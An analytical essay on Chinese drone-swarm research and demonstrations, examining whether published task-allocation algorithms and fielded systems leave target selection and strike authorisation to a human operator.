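The same team flew a target-tracking test with three drones and one target. In their design, the mission supplies the area where a moving target should be, not its exact position. Each drone used recognition software to search its own video for the target. The three then circled the target at a radius of 100 metres, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that a building could not hide it from all of them. Because there was only one target, the test did not involve dividing targets among the drones.

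The design includes an allocator for each type of mission, which the onboard software starts when a mission arrives. In a tracking mission, the allocator decides which drones follow which targets. Liu Zhihong and colleagues mention market-based methods as one option and cite the MIT paper that introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm. They don't report which method, if any, ran during the flights.

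The operator gives broad commands, such as "search targets" or "track targets", and the ground station can send several in sequence. The operator therefore chooses the kind of mission, and software recognises the object to track. The tests involved no weapons, so the operator had no strike to authorise.

The operator of an armed version would need a good video link to make that decision. Liu Zhihong and colleagues send commands over a radio channel with low delay but little capacity, and pictures over a separate, higher-capacity channel. If the picture channel alone failed, an operator could still send permission to attack without being able to see the target. A third channel allows manual control of individual drones in an emergency.

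### Larger swarms and shorter accounts

*Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists Chinese flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 2017. The drones assembled in the air, split into groups for several targets and practised encirclement. The number of aircraft is a poor guide to how much the software decided, because even 200 drones could fly using only assignments made in advance. According to Wang Xiangke and colleagues, in most earlier studies each drone followed a path computed by the ground station and shared no information with the others.

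The entry in the same list closest to the subject, from 2018, is a flight test of task allocation modelled on wolf packs, which covered target assignment, tracking and encirclement. Zhao and colleagues describe it in one line, without giving the number of drones or targets or mentioning an operator. The algorithm may be related to the one in Duan, Yang and colleagues' *Unmanned aerial systems coordinate target allocation based on wolf behaviors* (2019), from the Beihang group that has long worked on such models, but the only evidence for this is the similar subject and date.

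The division of decisions is much clearer in the rules of a contest organised by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company. Ma Jun describes them in a *Global Times* report on the 200-drone record. The drones had to fly from take-off to landing without human intervention or satellite navigation. In one event they had to search a given area for real and dummy targets, and hitting a dummy cost points. The organisers set the search area and, through the scoring, the target values. The teams' software had to draw up the target list, match drones with targets and decide to attack. Ma wrote before the contest, so the report contains no results.

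In January 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) showed a much larger NUDT swarm and stated that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, Morris, Gao and Cheng report in *PLA Watch* (2026). Autonomous algorithms allocated the tasks, and the system could shift between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, adds that the university developed the algorithm through simulator training and live flights.

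This goes well beyond the formation places assigned in 2019, but switching a drone to a strike role does not determine which target it attacks. Morris and colleagues do not report the number of targets or any result that could be used to judge the assignments.

### Atlas: one target hit

CCTV showed CETC's Atlas swarm system in March 2026. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Each Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so launching all of them takes about two minutes and twenty seconds.

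According to its shot list, CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) showed viewers drones leaving the launcher, an operator at work, screens showing the test range, and a drone striking a target. The other details come from the narration and an engineer, Zhang Wei. The range held three similar-looking targets, and Zhang said that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the command vehicle among them and would now carry out an "autonomous strike".

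The demonstration tested recognition more than matching. There was only one target, so the software just had to pick a drone, and any armed drone within reach might have worked. Recognition was harder, but a system choosing at random would still have picked the right vehicle one time in three, so a single success is weak evidence unless CETC publishes the number of attempts.

Someone presumably told the system to look for a command vehicle, although CCTV doesn't mention it. The narration places the identification before the drones launched, so an operator could have looked at the chosen vehicle and approved it before the launcher opened. The footage shows an operator working, but neither the pictures nor the narration show whether this person approved anything.

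CCTV also reports that one operator can control up to 96 drones. This doesn't rule out human approval of each target, because the number of approvals depends on the number of targets rather than drones. The demonstration would have needed only one approval.

The Chinese text, published on the news site Huanqiu, compares the operator to a person holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. It says the swarm-control algorithm lets drones share information and adjust their relative positions, which is closer to the formation flying of 2019 than to target assignment. The launch order can be changed so that scouts go first, or jamming drones go ahead of attack drones. Setting that order is a form of pre-assignment by drone type and doesn't require naming any targets.

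*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes CETC's engineers making a stronger claim in a state media video, that the drones can complete a mission together with no signal and without human control. Because a drone without a signal can't receive permission to attack, a person would have to authorise the strikes before the link failed, or the drones would attack without authorisation. Hosford's quotations don't show which CETC intends.

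### CETC's five capabilities

In September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an article on how to judge a swarm. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarises it. The institute warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and proposes five capabilities to examine instead:

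| Capability | What CETC claims for China | What it says is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses and jamming | The same for mixed swarms across air, land and sea |
| Situational awareness | Drones screen targets and see through camouflage by combining their data | Reliable detection of small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning and decision-making | Full mastery of formation changes, path planning and dynamic task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms | New tactics and adaptation to an opponent |
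| Mission execution | The whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between different kinds of vehicle and between services |
| Learning and evolution | Improvement through reinforcement learning | Fully autonomous learning during operations |

CETC is assessing a field in which it sells products, and Liang reports no test results to support the claims. CETC's admission that it still wants better detection of small targets in clutter is more informative than its claim that task allocation is fully mastered. By its own account, the software is better at dividing up targets than at finding some of them. That would be a reason to keep a person involved in the target list even where software does all the matching.

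The claim of mastery also covers an easier problem than many published algorithms do. Wang Feng and colleagues' particle swarm algorithm and Lü and colleagues' three auction methods all handle drones with different abilities. CETC says such mixed swarms will become viable gradually, after further breakthroughs.

Target screening appears under awareness and task allocation under planning, but no capability covers permission to strike.

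### Hongshan: strike plans written by software

The upgraded Hongshan system is due to appear at the Zhuhai air show from 7 to 13 December 2026, so everything known about the new version comes from announcements. Aerospace Times Feihong, a company under the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, developed the system. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, reports that the original version focused on coordinated swarm flights at the 2024 show. The new one is meant to connect drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers.

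The system takes in mission objectives, information about the surroundings and models of what each vehicle can do. It is supposed to use these to combine intelligence, simulate the battlefield, generate strike plans with AI and assess the results. A strike plan would normally match weapons with targets. Liang doesn't report whether a commander chooses between several plans, corrects one or simply receives it.

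The company plans to send commands from a centre in Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. That would show that the link works, but the commands could be anything from "take off" to permission for a particular strike. Liang writes that the vehicles will complete the whole operational process through closed-loop simulation, so visitors may see a simulated attack even if real vehicles respond to some of the commands.

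Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the *Global Times* that the remote vehicles need autonomous decision-making to make up for satellite delays. Delay is a good reason to let a drone steer itself around an obstacle, but a poor reason to let it approve its own target, because even a relay through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up adds only about a quarter of a second each way. A person needs far longer than that to look at a picture. Jamming is a more serious problem for human approval than delay.

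The public accounts from 2026 divide the four decisions as follows:

| Account | Target list | Target values | Matching | Strike authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT's 200 drones | Not stated | Not stated | Software allocates tasks | Not stated |
| Atlas | Software picks the object | Not stated | Not stated | "Autonomous strike"; operator's part not stated |
| CETC's article | Software screens targets | Not stated | Software allocates tasks | Not stated |
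| Hongshan | Not stated | Not stated | Probably software, within the strike plan | Not stated |

None of them expressly gives any of the four decisions to a person, and none mentions target values.

### From papers to fielded systems

No known public source links a named published algorithm to a fielded Chinese swarm. The known links are shared researchers. Shen Lincheng, who co-wrote both NUDT flight papers, also co-wrote the university's 2007 papers on contract nets for armed drones. Xiang Xiaojia, who co-wrote the architecture paper with Shen, is the NUDT researcher DroneXL cites on how the 200 drones withstand jamming. The same research community evidently works on both algorithms and aircraft, but its software may have changed completely between 2007 and 2026.

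The modular design makes it harder for outsiders to tell which algorithm a swarm is using. In the architecture of Liu Zhihong and colleagues, engineers can replace one allocator with another without changing the rest of the system. A swarm could use an auction for tracking and a central plan for a strike, and a spectator at a test range would probably see no difference.

Foreign assessments are more cautious than CETC's. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current swarm technology in general as one operator controlling several platforms, and notes that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. RUSI's description is not based on the Chinese tests. NUDT or CETC could disprove it for their own systems with a fairly modest publication covering a flight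 with several drones and several targets, with a record of which drone took which target and a log of what the operator approved.

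## Whether a paper without an operator describes a swarm without one

Without a public log of what operators approve, outsiders have to judge Chinese swarms largely by the algorithm papers, and few of those mention an operator. It is tempting to conclude that the swarms won't have one either. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If a person had to approve the targets or the strikes, the model would contain this approval.
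- Most of the published models don't contain it.
- Therefore, the designers want the swarm to choose its own targets.

The claim about the published models is the easiest to check.

### Eleven papers and four decisions

The table compares 11 Chinese papers on assigning combat tasks. Each describes its model and a test in enough detail to trace the four decisions, and the papers cover central planning, contract nets, auctions and coalitions. The selection favours recent papers and deliberately includes two in which people choose between plans, so the table can't show how common each arrangement is in the literature.

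"Person" means the authors give the decision to a pilot, commander or planner. Researchers who typed numbers into their own simulation don't count, because otherwise every value in every paper would count as coming from a person. "Software" includes sensors that list whatever they detect. "Not stated" also covers models that leave the decision out.

| Paper | Target list | Target values | Matching | Strike authorisation |
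|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Ming and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Xu Ke and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Li Xiangmin and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Software | Not stated | Person, from the software's plans | Not stated |
| Wang Feng and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
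| Zhang Jiandong and colleagues | Not stated | Person, through the choice of plan | Person before the mission, software during it | Not stated |
| Jiang and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Lü and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Wang Chen and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Wang Jingyu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
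| Qin and colleagues, six known targets | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Not stated |
| Qin and colleagues, two new targets | Software | Software, at a preset figure | Software | Software |

Of the 48 entries, 31 are "not stated". Three involve a person, none of them in strike authorisation. The premise about the published models therefore holds for this selection. But the conclusion requires reading "not stated" as "software", and only one row has software making all four decisions.

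Even that row is consistent with a human decision. A commander could have authorised every strike in the area before take-off, although nobody could have approved Qin and colleagues' new targets one by one before the drones found them.

The conclusion also runs two decisions together, since a swarm that attacks without asking has not necessarily chosen its own targets.

### What assignment models leave out

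The premise that a model would include human approval is much weaker, because researchers leave a great deal out of their models. *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, by Xue Jian and colleagues, compares eight papers on target assignment by five features, none of which is the presence of an operator. Only three of the eight papers consider the threat that targets pose, two omit time limits, and one omits resource limits. Leaving out the threat does not imply that the other five teams expect the enemy not to shoot back.

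Approval is also easy to omit because it may have no effect on the best plan. Suppose a person approves the attack on target $j$ with probability $q_j$, and a refused attack scores nothing. The expected total of a plan is then

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_j\, s_{ij}\, x_{ij}.$$

If the person is equally likely to approve every target, $q_j$ is the same for all of them. With $q_j = 0.5$, the values of the two plans in the basic model's example fall from 16 and 11 to 8 and 5.5, but their ranking stays the same. So an engineer who only wants the best plan can drop $q_j$ from the formula.

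This changes if some targets are harder to approve than others. Suppose a drone can attack a radar beside a school for 10 points or an isolated one for 6. If the chances of approval are 0.5 and 0.9, the expected scores are 5 and 5.4, so the drone should head for the isolated radar. Waiting for the operator's answer can also change the plan if targets lose value every second.

A paper that only minimises distance has little reason to mention an operator's approval, but authors who time each attack to the second should include the wait for approval if they expect one. The omission is therefore stronger evidence of a swarm without an operator in Qin and colleagues' paper than in Zhao Ming and colleagues'.

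American research shows that an algorithm can be published with no operator in its model and later be used in a system that attacks only with human permission. The 2009 MIT paper that introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm models vehicles, tasks and bids, but no operator. Three years later, Clare, Cummings and colleagues used the same algorithm in their experiment, where people identified every target and approved every weapon launch.

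The Chinese *Overview on Task Allocation Methods for Cooperative Multi-target Attack* mentions another American case, in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory planned reconnaissance by Global Hawk and Predator drones as a vehicle routing problem, the kind a delivery company solves for its vans. Such models normally contain vehicles, stops and routes but no pilots, although crews on the ground flew the Predator by remote control. The overview also traces mission planning software to American systems of the 1970s. Later versions, including one that the US Army supplied to battalions and companies, helped people plan.

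Civilian researchers leave out the operator too. *Towards Effcient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026) models drones and tasks as a graph, with links for radio contact and task order. The graph has no node for an operator, but that is hardly evidence that survey firms plan to fly drones without supervision.

Approval could also belong to another part of the system. The overview notes that mission planning systems have many modules and that most researchers have studied only task allocation and route planning. This only partly supports the objection, because the modules the overview recommends for further study include threat assessment and tactical decision-making but not a commander's approval.

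The objection applies less well to Xue and colleagues, who cover the whole sequence from observing the enemy to acting. They organise this sequence by the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force strategist John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. They divide the loop into eight research tasks, from assessing the situation to encircling the enemy, and none of them is human approval.

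A paper's omission of human approval is weak evidence that the swarm doesn't need it if authors usually leave it out anyway. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a swarm is as likely to need approval as not. If authors omit approval 90 per cent of the time when the swarm needs it, and always when it doesn't, one paper that omits it raises the probability that the swarm doesn't need approval from 50 to about 53 per cent. If authors omitted it only 20 per cent of the time when the swarm needed it, the probability would rise to 83 per cent. Nobody has measured the real figure, but the American examples suggest that it is high. Ten more such papers add little if their authors all follow the same convention.

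### Why some authors want the person out

A paper's statements about human control are better evidence than its omissions. The overview contains the plainest statement, a complaint about drones being under the control of ground commanders. But its call for autonomous attack technology cites a paper on models of solar panels, probably because of a mix-up in the reference list. This leaves the claim unsupported, and the overview doesn't test it. Engineers often open a paper with a claim of this kind to justify the work that follows. The same introduction also describes uncrewed equipment as something to "replace or assist" people, which leaves open how far it would replace them.

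Other papers address the problem of broken radio links. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (Zhang Dong, Fu Jinbo and colleagues, 2026) presents HG-STR, a method for swarms that search for targets and strike them while their network keeps fragmenting. Each drone builds a graph of the drones, moving targets and search areas around it, and uses a memory of earlier observations to keep its decisions stable when its view is interrupted. A drone that has lost contact with its neighbours has probably lost contact with its commander too, so waiting for approval could take the rest of the flight. Li Xiangmin and colleagues gave unreliable links and slow manual adjustment as reasons for autonomy, and Yang, Ni and colleagues cited the number of failures an operator would have to handle.

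The amount of data is another reason. Ditter (2025) reports in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* that Wu Minwen, a PLA senior colonel and professor at the National University of Defense Technology, recommends "algorithmization", which means having algorithms process large amounts of information.

Xue and colleagues are more concerned about human subjectivity. In five of the six methods they compare for judging an air battle, the software calculates the weights of factors such as speed and altitude, which they say largely avoids subjective influence. But someone still has to choose the factors. Their general formula for target assignment also weights gains and losses separately, and the balance between them determines how aggressive or cautious the swarm is. They don't say who sets that balance, though a commander would surely want to influence it.

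Each of these reasons supports automating only some of the decisions. For instance, worries about subjectivity concern the values assigned to targets, while broken links mainly affect strike authorisation.

The best evidence for a swarm without an operator comes from models that go straight from detection to attack, such as those of Lü and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues. These researchers modelled the step where an operator's approval would come, but left the approval out. They may have been simplifying, as the MIT team did, but the omission is harder to explain as convention.

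### Does a given target list mean that a person chose it?

A more reassuring reading of the same papers is that a person chooses the targets and the software only assigns drones to them. In most of the papers, the algorithm receives the target list as an input, so on this reading a person must have drawn it up.

In simulations, often nobody meaningfully selects the targets. The 40 targets in the 30-drone strike lay at random points on a map, so choosing them required no judgement about what they were.

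In a real system, the input to one program can be the output of another. In the chain that Xue and colleagues describe, threat assessment ranks the enemy's targets and guides the drones in choosing which to attack. In the overview, the drones likewise collect target information from their own sensors, from satellites or from reconnaissance aircraft before allocation begins. An assignment algorithm would process a target list the same way whether it came from image-recognition software or an intelligence officer.

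A target list can also grow during the mission, as it does in Qin and colleagues' test. Someone who looked only at the initial list would miss the targets added later, which matter most for human control.

The kind of target is probably a better clue to whether a person is involved than the mention of an operator. The command post, base and warehouse in Wang Jingyu and colleagues' paper come from prior intelligence, and a person most likely saw them listed at some point. A person is much less likely to have seen moving targets that a swarm finds during a search, as in Zhang Dong and colleagues' method.

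Even for fixed sites, requiring a person somewhere in the chain is a weak standard. An analyst who labels a building in a database as a warehouse hasn't decided that a swarm should attack it six months later.

### How outside analysts read the research

Press coverage of HG-STR went well beyond the research. The paper appeared online on 8 May 2026. On 1 June, the military news site SOFX published *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026), whose headline described the algorithm as designed to "find and kill them all". The phrase comes from an unnamed defence expert in Beijing quoted by the *South China Morning Post*, not from the researchers. The expert was imagining a future swarm receiving this as its final order before it loses contact. A person would still give that order, which would authorise every strike in advance.

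IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes a simulation with ten drones in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres and reports that the method could achieve a "100 per cent kill rate". If every target in a simulation is an enemy, that figure can't show whether the drones would avoid attacking civilians. SOFX reports that the researchers have yet to test the method in flight.

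The coverage had some basis, though. A method for finding and striking targets when communication links fail fits poorly with a requirement that a person approve each strike. Reporters could reasonably have written that the method suits a swarm that cannot reach an operator for approval, without claiming that anyone had decided to deploy one.

eWeek's *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* covers research modelled on hawks, wolves and coyotes, and describes the resulting weapons as needing minimal human input. In some scenarios, the machines pick out weaker opponents, as a predator would. That is a rule about which targets to prefer, and a drone could follow it and still wait for permission to fire.

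Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published material that supports both answers. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in *The Diplomat*, according to which the PLA seeks to delegate battlefield decision-making to AI to enable strikes with minimal human oversight. "Battlefield decision-making" could mean any of the four decisions. The phrase would cover an army that delegated only the matching, even though its officers could still approve every strike.

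CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* finds that, contrary to some American accounts, many Chinese experts worry about military AI that isn't trustworthy enough, and about poor data, sensors and testing. These concerns make it harder to treat an algorithm paper as a statement of national policy. But they don't amount to a commitment to human approval, because an expert who objects to unreliable AI may drop the objection once the tests improve.

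Ditter, at the American research organisation CNA, is more careful than the press but uses one word for several decisions. The study's central finding is that the PLA is developing "autonomous drone swarm technology" for a possible invasion of Taiwan. It doesn't separate choosing the targets from matching them with drones or from permission to fire, although several of the Chinese sources it cites have people in command:

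- In a 2022 article, a command ship directs uncrewed aircraft and boats and receives their data.
- In a 2020 plan for landing on an island, swarms send intelligence to a command post to support its decisions.
- In a 2021 exercise, according to state television, a swarm scouted first and troops then carried out the strikes, although a Chinese journal later wrote that some of the drones made suicide attacks.

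Ditter describes a 2024 simulation of a blockade that comes closer to including a check before a strike. In the simulation, small drones inspect targets more closely when the data on them need confirmation. It is unclear whether a person or a program confirms the data.

Most of these articles discuss how to use a swarm, not how to program one, so their authors have a reason to describe who commands whom. This is further evidence that algorithm papers leave out operators partly because of the papers' purpose. But Ditter concentrates on concepts and exercises, and so understates how much the published algorithms automate. The study doesn't cover designs like Qin and colleagues', in which software adds a target and attacks it, or consider who sets the target values.

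Calls for faster command are also easy to mistake for calls for autonomy. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, cite Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, and argue that drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command. A shorter chain could still leave the decision to a person, such as a captain instead of a general.

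DroneXL adds that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let officers decide. Leaders who distrust junior officers might also distrust software to make decisions, or they might prefer it because they can set its rules centrally.

Procurement documents may be a better place to look for the operator. CSET has examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals. A request for a swarm control station might specify a screen for approving strikes, a detail with little relevance to a paper on an auction algorithm.
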